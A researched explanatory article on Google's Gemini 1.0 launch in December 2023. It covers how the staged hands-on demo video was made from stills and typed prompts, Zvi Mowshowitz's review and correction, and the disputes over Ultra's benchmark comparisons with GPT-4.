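# Google's edited Gemini 1.0 demo video and Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the launch

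## What did Google launch in December 2023, and what did Mowshowitz make of it?

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, a family of large language models. Such models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but Google designed Gemini to handle images, sound and video as well. The company presented the largest model as better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Critics soon focused on a launch video and on test scores for a model that the public could not yet use. The video seemed to show a live spoken conversation, but Google had made it from still images and typed requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of AI developments, published his assessment the day after the announcement and revised it when he learned more about the video.

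Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI when it launched Gemini. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had pushed Google to release its own chatbot, Bard, as Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public*. In February 2023, Google promoted Bard with a sample answer that said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A ground-based telescope in Chile had done that in 2004, as Bove (2023) pointed out in *A robot’s $100 billion error*. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 9% on the day the news spread, a loss of about $100 billion in market value according to Olson (2023) in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. Google therefore had good reason to take care with its next demonstration.

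On the last day of 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* that he was still surprised nobody had beaten GPT-4. Many people had expected Gemini to do so. In *AI #27*, a weekly update from the late summer of 2023, Mowshowitz relayed reports that Google would use five times as much computation to train Gemini as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and he expected a substantially better model. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an 82% chance that Gemini would appear before the end of the year, and similar odds that it would surpass GPT-4 on release.

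### What the public could try on launch day

In *Introducing Gemini* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, described three sizes of the model. Gemini Ultra, the largest, was for highly complex tasks, and Gemini Pro, the middle size, was for a wide range of everyday uses. Gemini Nano was small enough to run on a phone and came in two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Google did not disclose the parameter counts of Pro and Ultra.

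On 6 December Google added Pro to the English version of Bard in more than 170 countries and territories. It also added Nano to its Pixel 8 Pro phone, where the model summarized recordings and suggested replies to messages. Developers got access to Pro on 13 December. Google was still running safety checks on Ultra, including tests in which outsiders tried to provoke bad behavior, and planned to release it early in 2024 through a new chatbot with the working name Bard Advanced.

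Most of the publicity was nevertheless about Ultra, and much of it emphasized the word "multimodal", which means that a model can take in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, audio and video. A prompt is whatever a user gives a model to get an answer, such as a typed question, a question with a picture attached, or a whole conversation so far. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Google reported that Ultra had set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, and viewers took the launch video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", to show Ultra in use.

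Bard users got something much more modest that day. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, a newsletter article of 18 December, says its writer was eager to try the new image and audio abilities, but then learned from Bard's release notes that Pro accepted only text prompts for now. The article rates Pro as roughly level with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model. The journalist Casey Newton had made the same comparison at the launch in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, where he described Ultra as the rival to OpenAI's best. The subtitle of The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter piece *The Best AI Model in the World* did not distinguish between the model sizes. It announced that Gemini had surpassed GPT-4, although the claim applied only to Ultra and rested on Google's figures.

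### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase on the newsletter platform Substack, and much of his work also appears on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major subject. He says he publishes about five posts a week, one of them a long survey of AI news. He quotes other people extensively, adds his own comments, and warns readers that he cannot check everything and that corrections after posting are common. He was still writing this way in April 2026, when he reviewed Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, in at least three parts.

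Mowshowitz's review of the launch, *Gemini 1.0* (2023), appeared on LessWrong on 7 December. It begins with Google's announcements and works through the technical report Google published with them, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023). It then covers Bard briefly and turns to other people's reactions. The review is best read as a first reading of documents, since Mowshowitz had no more access to Ultra than anyone else.

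Mowshowitz started with the context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Google had trained Gemini on sequences of 32,768 tokens. To check that Ultra used the whole length, the Gemini Team put pairs of labels and values at the start of a text, added long filler, and then asked for the value that belonged to a given label. Ultra answered correctly 98% of the time, though looking up a value is easier than reasoning about a long document. Mowshowitz found the length "a bit low", below what GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude then offered, and expected later versions to extend it. OpenAI's business customers had been able to buy a version of GPT-4 with a context length of 32,000 tokens since the summer.

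The launch report contains little about training data. Google names the broad sources (web documents, books, code, images, audio and video) and describes some of the procedure. It filtered the data for quality and safety, searched for test questions that had slipped in, tried different mixtures on smaller models, and increased the share of specialized material toward the end of training. The report does not give the proportions or list individual sources. Mowshowitz thought that Google "wisely says little", but did not explain why. *Understanding AI* treated the reticence as a nuisance, noting that the description of the model's architecture ran to only four paragraphs. Mowshowitz did see a "massive hint" about the undisclosed sizes of Pro and Ultra in a chart that compared their performance with that of the two Nano models. The hint is weaker than he suggested, because Nano's scores are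 a poor guide to how performance grows with size in the rest of the family. Google had produced Nano by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and had trained its smaller models on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

The gain that impressed Mowshowitz was in speech recognition, which is usually measured by word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words. On English recordings from YouTube, Pro had a rate of 4.9% and the smaller Nano model 5.5%, compared with 6.5% for OpenAI's transcription model Whisper. On VoxPopuli, a benchmark with recordings in 14 languages, the rates were 9.1% for Pro and 15.9% for Whisper. He believed users would notice such a difference, and was pleased that a model on a phone could outdo Whisper.

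Some of these results need qualifying. The YouTube test is internal to Google. Pro's largest apparent gain, an error rate of 7.6% against Whisper's 17.6%, was on FLEURS, a benchmark that covered 62 languages in this comparison. Google had trained Pro on the FLEURS training set, and the Gemini Team disclosed that without that data the error rate was 15.8%, slightly better than Whisper's but clearly worse than the 11.8% of Google's own earlier speech model. As Mowshowitz noticed, Google had also not yet tested Ultra on audio. It still counted the five speech benchmarks among the 30 records it credited to Ultra.

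Google had given Gemini Pro extra training to make fewer factual errors, stick to the sources in a prompt, and admit when a question had no answer. Mowshowitz questioned whether this had worked very well, but said he might be misreading the numbers. In the revised version of the launch report, the share of inaccurate answers falls from 6.7% to 3.8%, faithful use of sources rises from 40% to 60%, and the model recognizes 69% of unanswerable questions, up from none. These are real improvements, so his doubt was too strong, though a model that strays from its sources in four cases out of ten still needs checking. Liedtke and O'Brien report that Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told reporters at the launch that factuality was "an unsolved research problem".

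Mowshowitz found it remarkable that the sample answers in the appendix were all so unimpressive, given that Google had chosen them. One responds to a video of a soccer player with advice on how the player could strike the ball better. He also complained that Google boasted of answers that mix text and pictures but offered no example, only some "bizarrely tiny" images. That complaint is overstated, at least for the revised report, which shows Ultra responding to two colors of yarn with written suggestions and pictures of what to make from them.

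Mowshowitz was more hopeful about Bard. He wrote that Pro should be a substantial upgrade, and that even the old Bard had helped his son with homework so well that he preferred it to ChatGPT for that. He also cited a user who was finally willing to recommend Bard, largely because of its links to Gmail, YouTube and Maps. He left open whether people would have much use for Bard alongside ChatGPT and Claude.

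Mowshowitz attributed Google's position to its size and internal processes, which he argued slowed or derailed innovation despite the company's ample talent and resources. He also argued that Google had particular trouble combining the work of different teams into a practical product. He gave no evidence for either claim in the review. The launch partly fits his account, since Google had a model that it ranked above GPT-4 but only a weaker one ready for the public. However, such a delay proves little about bureaucracy. OpenAI, a far smaller company, had held GPT-4 back for eight months of safety testing, as Mowshowitz had noted in *AI #27*.

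### The reactions he collected, and his verdict

Commentators were divided, and almost all of them were judging a model they had not used. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the programming platform Replit, was the most enthusiastic, writing after he saw the hands-on video that it "fundamentally changes how humans work with computers". Mowshowitz doubted this even if the video was real. He had expected most of the abilities it showed, and the rest did not seem important to him, though he allowed that a smooth combination of camera, speech and model could be very useful.

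Simeon, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, described Gemini as GPT-4 with slightly more multimodality and capability, which might matter more for Google's products than for the state of the art. Roon, a pseudonymous poster on AI, congratulated the team on what seemed to be the best multimodal ability in the world. He thought the score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was "a bit fake", but believed the gains in programming were real.

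The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on Google's Gemini and GPT-4* that Google had only matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4. He thought this was bad for OpenAI commercially, because its product was no longer unique. He also asked whether large language models were close to a plateau, since a company with Google's resources should have been able to do better. Mowshowitz made fun of the argument for implying that OpenAI was worth less both because Gemini was so good and because it was not good enough. The two points are compatible, however, because a company that has lost its lead is in a worse position if the technology offers no easy way to regain it.

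David Manheim made the technical point more cautiously, and Mowshowitz thought he had it about right. Manheim, who said he had not used the system, wrote that if Gemini was only slightly better than GPT-4, that was slight evidence against the acceleration many people had feared or predicted. A single launch could hardly support a stronger conclusion. Models have advanced rapidly in the years since, without the plateau that Marcus suspected.

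Mowshowitz thought it was too soon to tell. In his view, Google was still a long way from beating OpenAI, but it was the only company so far that might be a serious rival. Before Gemini, he thought, Anthropic had come nearest, by giving Claude a longer context. In the summer he had expected a clearly superior model, so he was disappointed to get a possible equal that he could not try.

Ultra reached the public in February 2024, when Google renamed Bard as Gemini and sold access to Ultra as Gemini Advanced for $19.99 a month. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* records that users still disagreed about the model, with some placing it at the level of GPT-4 and others deeply disappointed. A year after GPT-4's release, Marcus wrote in *It’s been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations* that nobody, including Google, had yet beaten it decisively.

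## How was the hands-on video made, and how far did it depart from what Gemini did?

Google's *Hands-on with Gemini* (2023), a video of about six minutes, shows a pair of hands drawing, pointing and moving objects on a table while a person asks questions aloud. A synthetic voice answers almost at once, and sometimes comments on what the hands are doing before anyone asks. A viewer would naturally assume that the model was responding to live video and audio.

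Boing Boing's *Watch Google's Gemini AI show off its capabilities in mind blowing demo* (2023), written on launch day, records what a trusting viewer saw. The person draws a squiggle, and the voice calls it a squiggly line. As the person adds to the drawing, the voice recognizes a bird and then, once there are waves around it, a duck. The person puts a blue rubber duck on the table, and the voice says "What the quack?" The voice is unsure what the duck is made of until a squeeze makes it squeak, and then concludes that it is rubber and will float. Later the person and the voice play a geography game on a paper map. The person then crumples the map into a ball, hides it under one of three cups and shuffles them, and the voice picks the right cup.

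After seeing the video, Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, wondered whether a "fledgling Gemini 2.0" might attend a board meeting the following year and contribute intelligently. The software engineer Grady Booch replied, "You've been deceived, Chris." Creative Collaboration's *Google’s best Gemini AI demo video was fabricated* (2023) quotes the exchange.

### From footage to finished video

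Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, was the first to report how Google made the video. Google filmed the hands doing the activities, then gave Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts and collected its written answers. According to Creative Collaboration, Google's staff picked the best exchanges and edited them together with a synthetic voice for the model. The human voice was reading out typed prompts. As Olson wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s Tricky Gemini Demo*, this was quite different from a smooth voice conversation with a model that watched and responded in real time.

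Google had already made much of this public on the day of the launch, in a making-of post on its developer blog by Alexander Chen, a creative director at the company. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) presents prompts and answers for several of the scenes, described as "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video. The post is the best evidence of how much help the model needed, but it is a guide for developers, not a complete record of the production.

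### The video and the making-of post compared

In the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and the voice says, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!" Chen first showed Gemini a separate picture of each gesture and asked what it saw. Gemini described the open hand correctly but mistook the two fingers of "scissors" for the number two and the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen then showed it all three gestures together and asked, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Gemini named the game. When shown another sequence, it also identified that the player was alternating between rock and scissors, and advised more random choices.

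Devin Coldewey compared the two versions in TechCrunch and inferred that the model could not reason from individual gestures and had to see all three at once. Chen's examples do not quite prove this, because he never tried the hint with a single picture. They do show that someone helped the model in the documented exchange by grouping the gestures and telling it that they belonged to a game, and the video leaves out both kinds of help.

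The planets scene leaves out part of the written prompt. In the video, the person lays out sketches of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks whether the order is correct, and the voice replies that it should be sun, Earth, Saturn. Chen's written prompt also included the sentence "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Without it, the question has more than one good answer, since sun, Saturn, Earth is the right order by size. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, later posted a version in which the model got the answer without the remark about distance. But TechCrunch noted in an update that Vinyals had told the model in his prompt that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of the objects. This suggests that Gemini did not need the hint in Chen's post, though it still had guidance that was not in the video.

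The cup game needed the most preparation. Chen told Gemini that there were three cups in positions 1, 2 and 3, and wrote the starting state as "empty, empty, ball". He then gave two example swaps, each with pictures of hands on the cups, the numbers of the cups, and the new state. Swapping 2 and 3 gave "empty, ball, empty", and swapping 1 and 2 gave "ball, empty, empty". For the next swap he supplied only the pictures, and Gemini correctly answered that 1 and 3 had changed places and the ball was back in position 3.

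This is a real but limited achievement for a model working from pictures. Three cups allow only three swaps, and Chen's examples had already used the other two. He also admitted that Gemini would not always succeed, and that a "fake out move", in which the two empty cups change places, sometimes seemed to confuse it. That is the easiest case for a person following the ball, because the ball doesn't move. The ball had moved in both of Chen's examples, so Gemini may have been partly copying their pattern instead of following the ball.

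The map game is harder to reconcile with what Gemini did. In the video, the person asks the model to invent a game based on what it sees, and the voice proposes "guess the country". The making-of post shows that Chen typed in the idea himself. He told Gemini to think of a country and give a clue with only one correct answer, and said he would point to his guess on a map. He also included a sample round about Greenland, with one wrong guess and one right one. Gemini then produced a clue about kangaroos and koalas, rejected Chen's guess when he pointed to Brazil, and accepted it when he pointed to Australia.

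BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* concluded from this that Gemini had not invented the game. SiliconANGLE's *Google draws criticism for demo video* (2023) said that Gemini did invent a game, but only after detailed instructions and an example. The BBC's reading fits the post better, since the instructions already contain the whole game. But a Google spokesperson had also said that the user's voiceover consisted of "real excerpts from the actual prompts", and the spoken request for a game idea does not appear in Chen's prompt. Either Google used another prompt that Chen left out, in which case Gemini may have proposed the game, or the spokesperson was wrong about this scene.

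The post does not cover the duck scene, which opens the video and which many viewers remembered best, and this omission made Coldewey doubt that scene as well. The BBC found that Google had shown Gemini a still image and asked what the duck was made of, then told it in writing that the duck squeaked when squeezed, so the model never heard the squeak. It is less clear how Google made the drawing scene, in which the voice seems to follow the drawing stroke by stroke. Eli Collins of Google DeepMind told Bloomberg that this demonstration was still at the research stage and not part of Google's products, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023).

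Two of Chen's other examples show how much a questioner can contribute. In a magic trick with a coin, he asked Gemini five questions about a series of stills before it answered that the coin had been "palmed", or hidden in the hand. With two toy cars, he asked whether the left or the right one was more aerodynamic and told the model to use "specific visual details". DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* pointed out that the question is worded differently in the video. DailyAI also put the car question to Bard, which chose the wrong car. That test is weak evidence about the video, because Bard's text-only Gemini model presumably relied on other software to interpret the picture.

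### What Google disclosed, and where

The video itself includes some information about how it was made. According to Pixel Envy, Google says in an opening caption that it captured footage to test Gemini, "showing it a series of images" and asking it to reason about them. The law firm Kelley Drye also noted a line at the start that reads "Sequences shortened throughout."

Google put the rest of its disclosures in the video's YouTube description, where it wrote that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". Latency is the delay before an answer. Google also linked to Chen's post there and invited viewers to explore its "prompting approaches". Viewers had to click "more" to see the link and the line about latency. Kelley Drye described these disclosures in an article about an advertising inquiry that followed in 2024.

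A very careful viewer could have worked out from the opening caption that Gemini had received still images, but most people would have taken "a series of images" as a loose description of the moving footage. Pixel Envy wrote that Google did not lie if one reads the caption literally, but was not fully honest either. Neither the captions nor the description mentioned that the prompts were typed, so viewers had to open the post to find out. Pichai gave them little reason to look when he shared the video on X, saying that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action" (reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*).

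### Google's defense and Coldewey's objection

Vinyals responded on X on 7 December that all the user prompts and outputs in the video were real and that Google had only shortened them. He said the video illustrated "what the multimodal user experiences built with Gemini could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. He also shared a clip of Google's developer software, in which Gemini answered prompts that combined images and text. The Decoder said this was nothing like real-time video with speech, but accepted it as evidence that the model had the underlying abilities.

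Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, went further at a conference on 11 December, saying that the video was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reports that she acknowledged shortening some parts and said the video included that information.

Coldewey accepted that Gemini had probably generated the answers. He objected that recognizing a game from silent gestures and recognizing it from a prepared set of pictures with a hint are "fundamentally different interactions", and that only the second had taken place. Google had called the video a hands-on and described its contents as "some of our favorite interactions with Gemini", which implied that people had interacted with the model as the video showed. He thought nobody would have minded if Google had labeled the video a stylized representation of its tests. A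 Google spokesperson asked him to change the word "faked" in his headline, but he defended it.

Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* used Vinyals's own words to argue that a video of what something "could look like" is not a hands-on. The article acknowledged that Google had a reason to avoid a live demonstration. Amazon had given one for its Echo Show 8 earlier that year, and the slow responses had made the device look bad.

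Much of the dispute over whether the video was "real" arose because Google's representatives were talking about the words that went into and came out of the model, while Coldewey was talking about the conversation on the screen. The outputs, the speed, the form of the input and the prompts are best considered separately.

The outputs were probably real. Chen documented many similar answers, Vinyals reproduced some of the behavior, and even Coldewey did not claim that Google had made the answers up. But shortening cannot explain every difference. The answers in Chen's post do not include "I know what you're doing!" or the Great Barrier Reef, which Boing Boing's account includes in the clue about Australia. These words may come from unpublished runs of the model, or editors may have added them. Google also selected the answers and gave no success rates, so viewers could not tell how often Gemini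 would have done as well.

Google admitted that the video showed Gemini answering faster than it really had, but did not say how long the answers had taken. Creative Collaboration noted that in 2023, running images and text through a large model required so much computation that interpreting video in real time was largely impractical. This was one of the first reasons experts became suspicious.

The video also misrepresented the form of the input, which matters more than the delay. Whoever selects still frames has already decided which moments are important. A live system must do that itself, and also recognize when the speaker has finished and when to speak up. Typed text also removes the risk of mishearing. Even a faster version of the Gemini that Google tested would therefore not have been the assistant shown in the video.

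Viewers heard only part of the prompts, as the spokesperson conceded by calling them "real excerpts". The missing parts included the hint about the game, the instruction about the planets and the worked examples for the cups. A viewer who tried the spoken questions alone might well have got worse answers. At least one Google employee shared this concern, saying that the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results, according to The Decoder, which cited reports by Bloomberg and The Information. Google did give better information in Chen's post, which developers were the most likely to read.

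Vinyals's statement was therefore mostly accurate about the text but incomplete about everything else. Hsiao's description of the video as "completely real" was wrong. Coldewey was right that Google had not recorded the conversation it showed, though "fake" is too strong a word for the abilities behind it. The BBC considered Gemini impressive even with still images and typed prompts, but very similar in ability to GPT-4, which could also interpret pictures. The live conversation would have set Gemini apart, but Google had created it by editing. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote in TheWrap's *Google’s Gemini Marketing Trick* that Google "really didn't have to exaggerate" because the model had lived up to the hype.

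### Mowshowitz changes his mind

Mowshowitz seems to have given Google the benefit of the doubt at first. A reader commenting on his review asked what he meant by saying that the video "wasn't faked", and pointed out that it was made from still photos and text prompts, put together afterward. After rereading the review, the reader concluded that Mowshowitz had seen the accusations and the making-of post but doubted that Google would do such a thing.

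Mowshowitz's revised review opens with a notice saying he "did not fully appreciate how fake" the demonstration was. He now answers the question of whether Google faked the video with "Yes. Just yes. Shame on Google on several levels." A copy of the post in an audio feed, dated 7 December, already includes the notice, so he made the change quickly. The revised version still quotes the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who reasoned that because the video came from Google itself, it "might be cherry picked, but not faked".

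Wiblin's assumption was reasonable, since a large company takes a real risk by misrepresenting its product, but it failed here because Google could mislead people without inventing any answers. Mowshowitz followed a safer rule. He wrote that everything in such a presentation is there because someone chose it, and that viewers should trust it less as the production value rises.

The correction changed Mowshowitz's opinion of Google more than his opinion of Gemini. He wrote that even when he believed the video, his main impression was of "big lame dad energy", and he was "kind of bored". This suggests that he did not condemn the video out of disappointment.

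### When live conversation arrived

Google took some time to offer what the video had seemed to show. Four months later, Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini Demo* described the abilities in it as "still nowhere close to reality". In May 2024, Google demonstrated Project Astra, a research prototype of an assistant, at its annual developer conference. Astra could follow spoken questions and a live video feed at the same time, according to Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, and attendees could try it.

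Developers outside the company got a comparable ability in December 2024, a year after the video, when Google released its Multimodal Live API, which let their software send continuous sound and video to a model. In 2025 Google added camera sharing to Gemini Live, the spoken conversation mode of its app, so ordinary users could show things to the model while talking to it. Live conversation is now a standard use of Google's models. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on an April 2026 talk, describes Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as a model for spoken conversation that takes in text, voice and vision in real time.

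These products support part of Vinyals's defense, because the video turned out to be a fairly good illustration of what Google would later build. But they don't show that the video was accurate in 2023, because Google had presented the scenes as tests of a model it already had, and the later products run on newer models with software designed for live sound and video.

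## Did Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4, as Google's tables said?

Google claimed 30 records for Ultra, the most prominent on MMLU. According to Gizmodo, Eli Collins told reporters at the launch that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts on the benchmark. Ultra answered 90.04% of the questions correctly. The benchmark's creators put human experts at 89.8%, and GPT-4 held the previous record with 86.4%. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so Ultra's lead over the experts was about 34 questions.

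Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 depended on how Google asked the questions. GPT-4's 86.4% was OpenAI's own figure for the usual 5-shot setting, in which the model sees five solved examples before each question. Google got 90.04% with a more elaborate method of its own, marked CoT@32 in its tables. Google's Gemini product page still showed the two scores side by side in early 2024, with a footnote saying that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

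The launch report contains fairer comparisons, which use the same prompting method for both models. With 5-shot prompting, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. With CoT@32, Ultra scored 90.04% and GPT-4 87.29%. The winning margin was nearly the same in both comparisons.

### How Google reached 90%

Chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can reach different answers to the same question. The Gemini Team used this disagreement to decide when to trust the reasoning, in a method they called uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

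Suppose the method requires at least 20 matching answers out of 32. The model works through a question 32 times, and 24 of these samples end with answer B, so B becomes its final answer. On another question, 14 samples end with C, 10 with A and 8 with D. C has the most votes but falls short of 20, so the method discards all 32 samples and uses the greedy answer, which the model gives without any reasoning by always taking its most likely output. The final answer could then be A, even though more samples chose C.

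Google set the actual threshold separately for each model, using validation questions separate from the test. In an appendix, the Gemini Team compared the full method with its two components. The greedy scores in the table are different measurements from the 5-shot scores.

| How the model answered MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
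| 32 chain-of-thought samples alone | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed chain of thought, 32 samples | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Google did not explain why its greedy score for GPT-4 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's 5-shot score. A different prompt or model version could account for the difference.

The appendix figures also let readers calculate where Ultra's gain came from. On questions where enough samples agreed, reasoning added 6 points to Ultra's greedy score. On the others, falling back to the greedy answer added 5 points compared with using the samples alone. For GPT-4, reasoning added 3.1 points and the fallback added nothing. When the samples disagreed, Ultra's reasoning was thus often worse than its greedy answer. Google's method corrected for this weakness, which GPT-4 did not share.

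In the launch announcement, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the method let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" and improve on its first impression. This was true only when the sampled answers agreed. When they disagreed, presumably on some of the hardest questions, the method discarded them and used Gemini's first impression.

### Was Google gaming the benchmark?

Mowshowitz was suspicious of Ultra's score "above 90%" and remarked sarcastically on the coincidence that it was 90.04%, just above both a round number and the human experts' score. He also saw a problem with the comparison, because Ultra had a lower 5-shot score than GPT-4 and gained much more from CoT@32.

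The choice of method gives his suspicion some support. Google introduced it in the same report as the record, and of the four methods in the table, only this one puts Ultra ahead of GPT-4. With 32 samples alone, Ultra would have scored almost five points below the experts. The method also takes a lot of computing, since it can require 33 answers to a single question. Mowshowitz hoped that chatbots would one day let paying users switch it on, but a score that depends on it is a poor guide to the single answer a user normally gets.

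None of this proves that Google rigged the result. It chose the thresholds on validation questions, applied the same method to GPT-4 with a separate threshold, and on launch day published the comparison that GPT-4 won. Some doubt remains about how Google settled on the method. If its researchers had tried many methods on the test questions and kept the one that passed 90%, the score would be too high even with properly chosen thresholds. The only evidence that they did so is that the score was just over 90%, which is weak evidence.

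The criticism of the headline is easier to support. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* (2023) called Google's message "somewhat misleading", because Ultra scored below GPT-4 under the standard method. Readers could learn this from the launch report, but the product page gave only the mismatched pair of scores and the footnote.

### The other records

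Joey Krug, whom Mowshowitz cites, complained that Google had fudged its benchmarks across the board, and he was partly right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Ultra's 94.4% came from taking the most common answer among 32 samples. Google compared this with 92% for GPT-4 and wrote that both scores used the same technique, but its table shows that GPT-4's score used extra training and five worked examples instead. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images, the launch report's introduction puts Ultra more than five points ahead with 62.4%, again from 32 samples. With one answer from each model, Ultra scored 59.4% and GPT-4 scored 56.8%. Pichai and Hassabis used the 59.4% figure in their announcement.

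In other, more even-handed comparisons, Ultra's lead was small. Google did its own testing of GPT-4 on four more text benchmarks, giving both models the same number of examples. Ultra led by 0.3 points on MATH (competition problems), 0.5 on BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), 0.6 on translation, and 1.0 on Natural2Code, a programming benchmark that Google had written and kept off the web. Google also gave the models 150 recent problems from American mathematics competitions. Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of about three problems.

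Google's total of 30 records for Ultra includes all nine image benchmarks, but on two of them Ultra's score was the best only among general-purpose models. The Gemini Team lists higher scores by older Google models, 81.4% against Ultra's 79.5% for questions about science diagrams and 86.1% against 77.8% for questions about ordinary photographs. Google reasonably pointed out that the comparison was uneven because those older models had received special training for each benchmark.

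Google acknowledged that Ultra trailed on two of the 12 text benchmarks. Google's older model PaLM 2 scored higher on WikiLingua, a summarization test, and GPT-4 scored much higher on HellaSwag.

### The HellaSwag dispute

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense. With ten examples in the prompt, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 95.3%. Google hinted that the reason might be data contamination, meaning that test questions or very similar ones were in a model's training data.

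To show how much this could matter, the Gemini Team trained Ultra and Pro for another hundred steps on website extracts that corresponded to the HellaSwag training set. Ultra's score rose to 96.0% and Pro's to 89.6%. These scores came from prompts with one example, so Ultra's should be compared with the 92.3% that GPT-4 scored when Google tested it in the same way, although 96.0% also exceeds GPT-4's 95.3%.

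The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of related text can raise a HellaSwag score considerably, but it is no evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on such text. Google did not say outright that OpenAI had, though Mowshowitz thought the implication was strong. He found Ultra's result disappointing even if Google was right. His disappointment was reasonable, because PaLM 2 had already scored 86.8%, only one percentage point below Ultra.

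Google's handling of HellaSwag also suggests that there were limits to what it would do for a record. It reported the lower score in its main table, although using the 96.0% would have let it claim a 31st win. It also left out another benchmark, LAMBADA, after finding problems with leaked data.

### "4.03 GPTs"

Mowshowitz tried to boil the table down to one number. He took the eight text benchmarks for which Google also listed a GPT-3.5 score and averaged them for each model. GPT-3.5 came to 61, GPT-4 to 79.05 and Ultra to 80.1. He then placed Ultra on a scale on which GPT-3.5 counts as 3.5 and GPT-4 as 4. The 18.05 points between the two OpenAI models are worth half a unit, and Ultra was 1.05 points above GPT-4:

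4 + 0.5 × 1.05 / 18.05 ≈ 4.03

Mowshowitz called the result "4.03 GPTs". If he could assume that Google had not chosen the benchmarks based on their results, he would have raised it to 4.1, because gains are harder to make at high scores.

The calculation is a useful addition to the count of 30 records because it shows how small most of the wins were. But the second decimal place means little. Mowshowitz's average for GPT-4 includes its CoT@32 score on MMLU. With 5-shot scores for both models, Ultra drops to 4.01, and without HellaSwag it rises to 4.06. Ultra's 7.5-point loss to GPT-4 on HellaSwag also nearly cancels its 7.4-point lead on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. For GPT-4's HumanEval score, Google used the 67% that OpenAI had reported.

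### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded within about a week. Its paper *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 90.10% on MMLU, just above Ultra's 90.04%. The researchers started with Medprompt, a prompting method they had developed for medical questions, which combines the results of several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. The record 90.10% came from an extended version, Medprompt+, which adds simpler prompts and uses GPT-4's confidence in the candidate answers to help choose between them. Microsoft acknowledged that Google had used a related way of combining complex and simple queries.

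Microsoft also listed higher scores for GPT-4 on benchmarks where it used much simpler prompts. GPT-4 solved 87.8% of the HumanEval tasks, compared with Ultra's 74.4%, and 68.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 53.2%. These gaps are far larger than most of the leads in Google's table. With Microsoft's figures in place of Google's, Mowshowitz's calculation would put Ultra at about 3.9 GPTs.

Microsoft's comparison was no fairer than Google's. Its chart identifies the model as GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, whereas several of the GPT-4 scores in Google's table were those OpenAI had published for the original model. Microsoft had also chosen prompts to suit GPT-4 and could only copy Ultra's scores from Google. Outsiders could not yet repeat the MMLU result through OpenAI's public service, because it did not provide the confidence scores that Medprompt+ needs. Still, Microsoft showed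 that a few days of work on prompts could eliminate Google's lead on MMLU.

The new record was worth about eight questions, and MMLU is not accurate enough for such a margin to matter. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that annotators checked a subset of the questions by hand, tracing them to their original sources where they could, and found errors in a non-negligible share. Correcting the benchmark automatically proved difficult. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. An error rate of just 1% would affect about 140 questions, four times the gap between Ultra and the human experts. In 2026, the leading models score so close to the maximum on MMLU that it no longer separates them.

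### What happened when outsiders could test the models

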